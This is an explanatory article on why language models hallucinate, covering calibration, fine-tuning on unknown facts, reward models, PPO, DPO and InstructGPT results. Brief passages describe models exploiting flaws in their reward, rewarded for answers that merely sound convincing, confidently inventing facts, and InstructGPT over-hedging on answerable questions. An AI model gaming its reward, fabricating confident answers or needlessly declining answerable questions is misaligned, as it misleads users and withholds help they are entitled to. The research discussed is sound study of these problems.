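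The bound also leaves some well-known hallucinations unexplained. Kalai and Vempala point out that references to books and articles usually appear several times on the web, so calibration alone doesn't explain why a model would invent them. Something else must explain the fabricated citations that Naboulsi found to be much more common after SFT. *Paper close reading*, an April 2026 critique, questions whether purely random facts are the main cause of hallucination. Its simpler account is that, in pre-training text, a sentence that starts to give someone's birthday nearly always continues with a date and not with "I don't know". This fits Gao's formula well, because people who don't know a birthday rarely write a sentence about it.

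### Calibrated probabilities and overconfident sentences

Gao's claim that imitation causes miscalibration seems to conflict with Kalai and Vempala's premise that base models are calibrated. Both can be right, because Gao's claim is about how confident the model's wording sounds, while Kalai and Vempala's premise is about the probabilities it assigns. In the painter example, the model gives Lyon 60% and Lille 40%. If the likelier city is right in 60% of such cases, those probabilities are calibrated. But the user sees only one sentence, with no percentage. If the software samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, that sentence will be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but it will always sound as if someone had looked up the answer.

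Calibration of individual tokens is an even weaker property. Kalai and Vempala give the example of old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two and are naturally calibrated at the token level, but write mostly gibberish. Kalai and Vempala's theorem therefore uses the probabilities of whole pieces of information, regardless of wording. Even that kind of calibration doesn't make a model express doubt in its sentences.

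Perfect imitation during SFT would leave the answer probabilities calibrated too, if the annotators' answers were correct. But the model would still hedge as often as the annotators did, so its hedging would reflect their knowledge rather than its own. In practice, post-training can also distort the probabilities. GPT-4's answer probabilities were well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

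### What the argument leaves open

The argument so far has considered only the information in the prompt, but the model's internal activity may also differ between familiar and unfamiliar questions. Training could link "I don't know" to that difference. Schulman thought that models can tell whether they know an answer, at least for simple questions.

*Paper close reading* describes a small test that points the same way. Kalai and colleagues had asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. In the later test, DeepSeek's current model also invented dates, but it admitted ignorance when the prompt explicitly offered that option. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 admitted ignorance without being offered it. The test used only one question, and a proper test would also check that the models don't decline questions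 they can answer.

Whether SFT teaches a model to use such a signal depends on the examples. If annotators decline the same obscure questions that the model can't answer, it will learn to abstain in roughly the right places, but if they look everything up, it will learn to answer even when it doesn't know. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to mirror the answers it saw for unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning. Developers can therefore teach it to say "I don't know" by making that the answer in those examples.

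Commenters on Goldberg's notes raised another objection, that if fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights, the Han Solo example should teach the model the film's name as well as the habit of answering, just as pre-training would. This is possible, but Becker and colleagues point out that a model needs a lot of evidence to learn a new fact reliably and that SFT uses comparatively little data. One example may therefore change when the model answers more than it changes what the model knows.

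Since pre-training already teaches a model to guess, it is also unclear how much SFT adds to the habit. SFT could even make a model invent less, perhaps because the examples are shorter and more careful than ordinary web text. One commenter cited OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, in which the SFT versions hallucinated less than both the base models and the RLHF versions. Another replied that the advantage over RLHF was small and appeared only at the largest model size. Goldberg's argument concerns only questions answered from memory, so a fair comparison would have to count those separately.

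The derivation gives a good reason to expect SFT on unknown facts to cause some harm, but finding out how much takes experiments, such as those in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), which cites both Gao and Goldberg.

### Schulman's remedy

Schulman proposed using demonstrations to teach a model how to express doubt, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. The demonstrations would include answers that admit uncertainty, challenge a false premise or acknowledge a mistake. Annotators can write such answers, but they can't match them to the gaps in the model's knowledge.

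Reinforcement learning can teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, because the model writes its own answers and the score depends on whether they are right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so it scores better than "I don't know" on average only when p is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the threshold rises to 75%. Nobody needs to know in advance which facts the model knows. Goldberg suggests a reward of this kind but warns that it is hard to get right, since the model may learn to say "I don't know" too often.

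The demonstrations still have to come first, because a model that never outputs "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it. Goldberg also suggests a way to avoid paying people to score every answer. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as one written by a person, so the human answer is used for grading rather than imitation.

Schulman saw several obstacles to this plan. At the time, OpenAI's reward model could rank two answers but not measure how much better one was, so it gave little guidance on how heavily to penalise a wrong answer compared with an admission of ignorance. The people comparing answers often lacked the information to check them, so they rewarded "what's convincing, what sounds right". Long answers often mix true and false statements, which makes them hard to score as a whole.

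Gao also warned that a model can exploit flaws in its reward. A KL penalty limits this, but it penalises all changes equally, including useful changes in how often the model expresses doubt. A strong penalty could therefore preserve the overconfidence that reinforcement learning is supposed to correct.

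## Experiments on fine-tuning with facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know could harm it in two ways. It might start making mistakes about things it used to know, such as putting Milan in Greece when the base model knew it was in Italy. It might also invent answers it never knew, such as the location of a small place called Benedict, when it could have said "I don't know". The imitation argument is about the second kind of error, but most of the experiments measure the first.

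### Four grades of knowledge

Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested the conjecture in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, a paper that later studies build on. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, on short factual questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from the public database Wikidata.

To find out whether the base model knew a fact, they asked for it ten times, each time after a different set of four sample questions with answers. Each time they recorded the greedy answer, which the model produces by always choosing the most probable token, and 16 more answers sampled with some randomness. These 170 answers put each fact into one of four grades:

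| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Any | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

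The "unknown" label seems reliable, because no model fine-tuned on facts of a single grade got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of 6,142 questions each, with different shares of unknown facts. They trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which point the model answered every training question correctly. They also scored the model at early stopping, the point where it did best on a separate set of questions, which came after 5 to 10 epochs. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pre-training.

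### How known facts go wrong

Test accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose, but most of the drop came late in training. The model learned unknown facts far more slowly than known ones, and at early stopping it had learned only a small fraction of them. Removing them from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy at early stopping. After 50 epochs, the model trained on the full set did clearly worse than one trained on only the known questions from that set, so a shortage of useful examples can't explain the whole decline.

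Training on a single grade shows the damage most clearly. The table gives the percentage of test questions that each model answered correctly:

| Training facts | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 epochs | Highly known questions, early stopping | Highly known questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
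| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

The overall scores are low partly because a third of the test questions were about unknown facts. When every training fact was unknown, overall accuracy was 37.5% at early stopping and 25.8% after 50 epochs. By then the model was wrong on more than 40% of the facts that the base model had always got right. The best training set contained maybe-known facts, which improved accuracy on other maybe-known facts without reducing it on highly known ones.

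A simple regression describes how the damage builds up:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Here K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. With that mix, accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs, which is close to the prediction. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy across training sets and epochs.

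The damage also spread to types of question absent from training. Learning where places are, for example, could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. The coefficients for these new question types were smaller, at +3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues took this spread as a sign that the model had learned more generally to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support.

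That interpretation is consistent with the imitation argument, but the accuracy scores aren't enough to confirm it. The model answered every question in these runs, regardless of its training data, so the scores measure wrong answers, not failures to abstain. Ordinary forgetting would also lower the scores. Gekhman and colleagues define a hallucination here as a wrong answer to a question the model could answer before fine-tuning, and they don't distinguish facts the model has lost from facts it still holds but fails to produce.

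### Early stopping and filtering

Because the model learns unknown facts slowly, one easy remedy is to stop training before it has learned them. This works less well when a training set mixes many tasks, because each may have a different best stopping point. Developers can instead filter out the unknown facts, which in this experiment prevented most of the late decline. Both remedies are suitable only when developers don't need the model to learn the new facts.

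Filtering the training data doesn't protect every known fact. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two newer models only on maybe-known facts, the grade that had worked best for PaLM. After training, 21% of the facts that Qwen2 7B had known well dropped to a lower grade, as did 14% for Llama 3 8B. Some of these changes are noise, because retesting an unchanged model also moves facts between grades, but Li and colleagues attribute a significant part of them to training. In a second round of training, they mixed some highly known facts back in to limit the losses.

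### Tests with invented people

Researchers can only estimate which real facts a model knows, so using invented people gives them more control. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on made-up biographies and then fine-tuned them on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred training steps, the models lost much of what they knew about the original people, before they had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped only partly. Fine-tuning on some of the original people did not cause this loss.

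They also found that as soon as the models began to learn facts about individuals, they made confident errors about people who were not in their training data. An ideal predictor with no information about a person would give each birthplace a probability equal to its overall frequency, but these models were more confident than that. This happened before any fine-tuning, so SFT is not the only source of confident guessing.

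Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, gave Qwen2.5 1.5B extra pre-training on some invented people so that facts about them would count as known. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about four types of fact, such as a person's university. When all the training facts of one type were unknown, the model's accuracy on that type fell by more than half, even for people it knew. A small number of unknown facts reduced accuracy severely if the fine-tuning data included no known facts of the same type, but much less if it included some. The overall share of unknown facts in a dataset can therefore be a poor guide to how much accuracy will fall.

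The damage spread mainly between questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. Dang and colleagues also found that training on unknown facts made the model pay less attention to the person's name in the question. When they added a penalty for changing the attention layers' output, the model made fewer errors on the type of fact it had been learning. Finishing the training with a small batch of known facts also helped. When that batch made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts.

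Researchers still disagree about the role of attention. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns stayed stable while their models lost facts, and they reproduced the main effects in a toy network with no attention. They attributed most of the loss to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and store much of a model's factual knowledge. The two studies used very different models, so both findings could be correct.

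### Learning new facts without losing old ones

The most detailed study of this forgetting is *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, by Guy Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other highly known facts left out of training. Any drop in the score therefore meant that the model was getting facts wrong that it had known before fine-tuning.

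During the first epoch or two, the model learned the question format, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it learned the unknown facts, that accuracy fell to 78%. When Kaplan and colleagues left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training with unknown facts left accuracy 11 to 12 points lower than training without them. Accuracy fell more on facts the models knew less securely, dropping about 21 points on maybe-known facts in the small model.

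They then looked for ways to stop the loss. One was to freeze some of the model's weights, so that training could change only the rest. The other was self-distillation, which trains a model to stay close to the outputs of an earlier copy of itself. They saved the copy after one epoch on known facts, when the model had learned the format but no new facts. The loss became

L = L_SFT + λ · KL(earlier copy ‖ current model)

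where the second term is a KL penalty like the one in RLHF, with the earlier copy as the reference model, and λ sets its strength.

| Training of the 1.5B model | Unknown facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
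| All weights, known facts only | None in training | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protected old facts because the model hardly learned any new ones. It still learned the question format, so this method may suit developers who want to change how a model responds without changing what it knows. In the two larger models, however, training the whole attention block wasn't restrictive enough, so Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one component of it.

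Self-distillation is more useful when the new facts matter, because the small model learned almost all of them and its accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 points. Methods that directly limited changes to the weights left accuracy on old facts between 80% and 83%. Applying the self-distillation penalty to only the 76 tokens to which the earlier copy gave the highest probability at each position was enough, but applying it to 76 random tokens did not reduce forgetting.

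Leaving out unknown facts had one drawback. Training on highly known facts alone lowered the small model's accuracy on weakly known facts from about 16% to under 5%, while training that included unknown facts left it at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on highly known facts may make it harder for the model to recall weakly known ones.

They also fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset, where facts are scattered through ordinary answers. Accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with standard SFT and 1.7 points below that same peak with self-distillation. Accuracy had first risen above the base model's, so the model trained with standard SFT ended only 2.6 points below its starting point, a loss of about six of the 229 test questions. Ordinary instruction data may therefore do much less damage than a training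 set in which half the facts are unknown.

### Copied habits, limited capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for why a model fine-tuned on unknown facts starts getting known facts wrong. If the model has learned by imitation to answer whether or not it knows the answer, any set of unknown facts should do similar damage. If it is running out of capacity, new facts should displace old facts of all kinds, and more new facts should do more damage. If new facts interfere with old ones about similar things, the damage should depend on how closely the new names resemble the old ones.

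To tell these apart, they taught the model to place imaginary locations in real countries. Some had names made from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question format and the countries were the same for both, and the model learned all the new facts in every run.

Accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points with a million name-like locations and by about 4 with a million random identifiers. Replacing the country names with invented ones or random labels made little difference, so the drop depended on the location names, not the answers.

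They then created two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like label with random ones. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the base model's internal representation of each kind was to its representations of real cities. They then trained on 10,000 locations of each kind:

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
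|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The more a new name resembled a real one, the more damage it did. This is good evidence for interference, because the similarities existed before training. It is also strong evidence against limited capacity as the cause, at least up to a million facts, because the random identifiers used capacity too.

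Changes in the model's representations also suggest interference. Training on name-like locations shifted its representations of known places by about 11%, compared with about 5% for random identifiers. Self-distillation kept the shift to about 5% even with name-like locations.

The evidence against a copied habit of guessing is weaker. A model could learn to guess about strings that start with "Loc_" without changing how it answers questions about ordinary place names. Random identifiers would then do little harm even if name-like ones had taught the model a broader habit of guessing. The graded results still favour interference as the main reason the model gets known facts wrong, but they don't rule out such a habit.

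### How similar names get mixed up

To explain the interference, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's factual knowledge as an associative memory, which stores links between pairs of items. Each subject, such as Milan, has a list of numbers called a key, written k. Each answer, such as Italy, has another list, written u. The memory W adds together the products of all the linked pairs, and the score of answer y for subject x is:

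s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x

The model gives the answer with the highest score. Learning a new subject j with answer a changes W, and so it also changes the scores for any old subject h:

change in s_y(h) = η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average of the answer vectors weighted by the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets measure how closely two vectors align. The last term is the overlap between the new subject and the old one. If all keys have length 1 and Bergadena's overlap with Milan is 0.7, learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes Milan towards Greece 70% as hard as it pushes Bergadena, compared with 10% if the overlap is 0.1.

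One such push rarely changes an answer, but thousands can add up. In the model, the chance of forgetting a fact depends on

m / (η√(S/d))

and rises as this ratio gets smaller. The margin m is the lead that the right answer had over its nearest rival before fine-tuning, and d is the number of dimensions in a key. S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old subject. More new facts and closer names therefore both increase forgetting, while a bigger margin protects a fact. This would explain why maybe-known facts suffer more than highly known ones. It would also explain why self-distillation works better than limiting changes to the weights, since it directly restrains the answer scores that interference changes.

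The theory predicts the order of the four kinds of name in the experiment, but it has trouble accounting for the number of names. If the measured similarities are used to measure overlap, S is about 40 times as large for a million random identifiers as for 10,000 name-like locations. The random identifiers should then cause more forgetting, but they caused a fall of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the locations. A different measure of overlap might remove the conflict. The derivation also assumes that every new fact has a different answer and that keys don't move during training, neither of which was true in the experiments. Kaplan and colleagues describe the theory as qualitative, and it is more convincing as an explanation of how interference could work than as a prediction of how much will occur.

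### Answering without knowledge

The held-out facts in this study were all highly known, so the model should have answered every question about them. The results therefore don't show whether the model had also become more willing to answer questions about places it knew nothing about. A model trained with self-distillation could retain every known fact and still invent a location for a place it doesn't know, such as Benedict.

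Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, test the imitation argument more directly. They start from the idea that a model can reduce its training loss on unfamiliar questions without learning the answers. It only has to learn what the answers to such questions usually look like. The best response of this kind is a "blind guess", which is the same whatever the question:

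P_unf = the answer probabilities that minimise the total loss over all unfamiliar training examples

With SFT, these probabilities match how often each answer appears in the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would default to these probabilities when given an unfamiliar question.

They first tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. In the first training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second, half were B and half were C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's towards an even split between B and C. Only the unfamiliar examples differed between the training sets, so they must have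 caused the difference in predictions.

The other test used TriviaQA and allowed the model to admit ignorance. Kang and colleagues counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model got more than 6 of 12 sampled answers wrong, and they compared three sets of training answers:

| Training answers | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
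| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for the same number of questions chosen at random, correct answers for the rest | No change in how often it said "I don't know" |

The random labels show that examples of abstention, however many, teach a model when to abstain only if they match the gaps in its own knowledge, which human annotators can't see. This is the strongest support among these experiments for the imitation argument. The model learned to answer unfamiliar questions when it was trained on correct answers to them, and to decline them when it was trained on "I don't know".

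Kang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with one another and not with the base model, so the experiment doesn't show how much ordinary SFT adds to the guessing that a base model already does. Each model was also trained on a single task and tested on questions of the same kind. A general assistant trained on many tasks might behave differently.

Gekhman and colleagues tried similar labels in a training set where half the facts were unknown to the model, replacing the answers for those facts with "I don't know". At early stopping, the model trained on this set answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% to 22% of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 43% to 36%, because the model declined some questions it would otherwise have got right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was the same after 50 epochs. The interference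 explanation would also predict this, since replacing the unknown answers left no new facts to learn.

For longer answers, one label for the whole response is too crude, because a biography can mix facts that the model knows with facts it doesn't. Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on 3,468 examples of real instruction data and compared ways of removing unknown claims from the training answers. One method cut claims to which the base model gave a low probability. Another asked the base model several questions about each claim and removed those that it couldn't recall consistently. The fine-tuned models then wrote biographies of 500 people:

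| Training answers | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,061 | 36.0% | 4 |
| Low-probability claims removed | 5,043 | 45.1% | 3 |
| Claims that failed the recall test removed | 2,561 | 56.2% | 252 |

Removing low-probability claims from the training data cut the number of unsupported claims by about a third, while the number of supported claims hardly changed. Since refusals didn't increase, this suggests that unknown claims in real training data encourage a model to make things up. Shorter answers alone don't explain the improvement either, because another model in the study made fewer than half as many claims as the original model, yet only 37.8% of them were supported.

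The result of the recall test is harder to interpret. The model that rewrote the training answers could replace an answer with a refusal when too little of it was left, so the fine-tuned model may have learned from those examples to refuse. The fine-tuned model also made about half as many supported claims, which is a large loss if users wanted the information.

Kang and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, using PPO and an answer key. In both of their reward schemes, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. The schemes differed only in the score for abstaining:

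| Points for abstaining | When answering scores better on average | Behaviour on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | Whenever the model has any chance of being right | More and more guesses |
| 0 | When its chance of being right is above 60% | More and more abstentions |

A random guess among four options earns −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. The results support Schulman's proposal that reinforcement learning can teach a model when to admit ignorance, but only if the reward makes abstaining worthwhile. Before reinforcement learning, the models had learned to abstain from demonstrations, as Schulman's plan requires, and did so on 40% of TriviaQA questions and 50% of MMLU questions.

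Answer keys are often unavailable, and the reward models used instead can make the same kind of blind guess. When Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct, the scores for unfamiliar material drifted towards the scores given to unfamiliar examples in training. If all of those examples were correct answers, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers even when they were false.

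## Reward models and PPO: how optimising for human preference changes answers

Kang and colleagues trained their reward models to judge whether answers were correct, but the reward models used in RLHF usually learn only which answers people prefer. Whether RLHF makes the language model more truthful depends on what those people noticed in the answers and how strongly training optimises for their preferences.

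The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes each step.

### From comparisons to scores

About 40 contractors wrote example answers for SFT. Then, for about 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine of the models' answers. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36.

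The reward model is a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Its loss on each pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer the annotator preferred and y_l is the other one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the gap between the scores into a probability that people prefer y_w, an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model. A gap of 0 means 50% and gives a loss of 0.69. A gap of 1 means 73%, and the loss falls to 0.31. If the gap is 1 in the wrong direction, the loss is 1.31.

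The reward model's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and no particular score means "true" or "acceptable". The gap measures how reliably people prefer one answer, not how much better it is. A minor mistake that everyone notices can therefore produce a larger gap than a serious factual error that few people check. This helps explain Schulman's complaint that such a reward model gives little guidance on how heavily to penalise a wrong answer.

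OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of some annotators. The models predicted those annotators' choices with 72.4% accuracy and other annotators' choices with 69.6%. The training data also reflected OpenAI's instructions, which told annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness. OpenAI reversed this order for the final evaluation.

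### The PPO update

Reinforcement learning then repeats the following steps:

1. The language model writes an answer to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer.
3. The software subtracts a KL penalty from the score.
4. A value model, which predicts the reward the language model should expect, provides a baseline. The difference between the actual and expected reward is the advantage, A.
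5. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one.

With the penalty, the reward for an answer is

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model (usually the SFT model), and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer loses some reward if the model has become more likely than the reference to give it, and gains some if the model has become less likely to. Averaged over the model's answers, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence between the two models. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02.

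PPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. InstructGPT used an ε of 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.30 when the model wrote it. If its advantage is positive, it stops pushing its own probability up once that reaches 0.36. If its advantage is negative, it stops pushing down at 0.24.

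InstructGPT's training split each batch of 512 answers into eight groups and updated the weights after each group. By the last group, the model differed slightly from the version that had generated the answers. Clipping keeps the model close to that earlier version, but many small clipped updates can still add up to a large change, so the KL penalty also keeps the model close to the reference model.

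### What the training aims for

The best possible model under this objective has a simple formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective. The average reward minus the penalty then becomes

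β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question. The reference model gives a hedged answer with a probability of 0.7 and a confident one with a probability of 0.3. The reward model scores them 0 and 1. The formula leaves the hedged answer's weight at 0.7 and multiplies the confident answer's weight by e^(1/β):

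| β | Multiplier | Probability of the confident answer |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9999 |

At a β of 0.5, the confident answer's weight is 0.3 × 7.4, or about 2.2. Dividing that by the total weight of 2.9 gives a probability of 0.76. Doubling both scores would have the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little unless you know the scale of the rewards.

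A score gap of 1 means that about 73% of annotators prefer the confident answer, but at a β of 0.1 the model gives that answer virtually every time. This is one way that RLHF can reduce variety in a model's answers.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the confident answer is true. If annotators can't check it and like its tone, RLHF makes the model sound more confident without giving it any new knowledge. If they prefer caution, the effect reverses. With the scores swapped and a β of 0.5, the hedged answer's probability rises from 0.70 to about 0.95. InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions to reward humility led annotators to favour hedging, and that the reward model learned this preference.

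### Reaching the same optimum with DPO

PPO needs a reward model, a value model and a constant supply of new answers. DPO avoids all three by rearranging the formula for the optimum:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put the language model's own probabilities into the reward model's loss:

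L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Minimising this loss on recorded comparisons trains the language model directly. In the example above, 73% of people prefer the confident answer, so the loss is lowest when the expression inside σ equals 1. With a β of 0.5, the confident answer must then be (0.3/0.7) × e² = 3.17 times as likely as the hedged one, which gives it a probability of 0.76, the same as before.

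Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a version without this weighting could cause the model's output to degenerate.

PPO and DPO share an optimum only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and there is enough data to estimate them. Real datasets often contain a single vote per pair, as most of InstructGPT's did. The loss on one such pair keeps falling as the gap widens, so training on that pair alone has no stopping point, at 0.76 or any other value. A separate reward model has the same weakness when it learns from single votes. The methods also learn from different answers. PPO uses scores for the model's current answers, while standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs and gets no feedback on new mistakes the model develops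 during training.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better, and its summaries and single-turn conversations were as good as PPO's or better. This shows that a much simpler method can compete with PPO at that scale. The results are weaker evidence about large general-purpose assistants, or about factual accuracy, which none of the three tasks was mainly designed to measure.

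### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Annotators preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the same-sized GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt to help it follow instructions. They even preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Annotators who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

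Comparing InstructGPT with SFT alone is a fairer test of what RLHF added, and the largest InstructGPT model won that comparison 73% of the time. Training that model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pre-training.

But RLHF also made the model worse at several older language tasks, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". Their remedy was to mix ordinary pre-training updates into the PPO updates:

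objective = average reward after the KL penalty + γ · average log π(x) over pre-training text

The constant γ, which they set to 27.8, controls the weight of the pre-training text. The table gives few-shot scores for the 175-billion-parameter models:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
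| DROP, calculations from a passage | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a likely continuation | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The remedy recovered most of these losses and did not noticeably affect annotators' preferences, so OpenAI used this version as InstructGPT. It worked less well without sample questions in the prompt: on DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5 and InstructGPT scored 15.2. The SFT model scored about the same as InstructGPT, at 15.8, so supervised fine-tuning can also cause such losses.

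In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, strengthening the KL penalty instead did not restore the scores on DROP and SQuADv2, even when β was raised a hundredfold, to 2. That increase also greatly reduced the reward. The scores may not have recovered because the penalty compares models only on answers to the training prompts, so it doesn't directly protect skills that those prompts don't exercise.

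### Did RLHF make InstructGPT invent more?

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers to tasks with supplied text, such as summaries, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Yet commentators often cite InstructGPT as evidence that RLHF makes hallucination worse. Both claims are compatible, because they use different baselines. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 announcement of the models, includes the missing figure for SFT:

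| Measure, all model sizes combined | GPT-3 | SFT alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented information, tasks with supplied text | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

The paper reports that InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, and the announcement reports 17.2%. By either figure, it did so less often than GPT-3 but at least twice as often as the SFT model. The combined results therefore contradict the commenter on Goldberg's notes who called SFT's advantage small, but we can't tell from them whether the advantage came mainly from the largest model.

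It is less clear that reinforcement learning caused the difference. The SFT model in the comparison had trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, but InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started from a different one, trained for two epochs with some pre-training text mixed in. The figures therefore don't compare the same model before and after RLHF.

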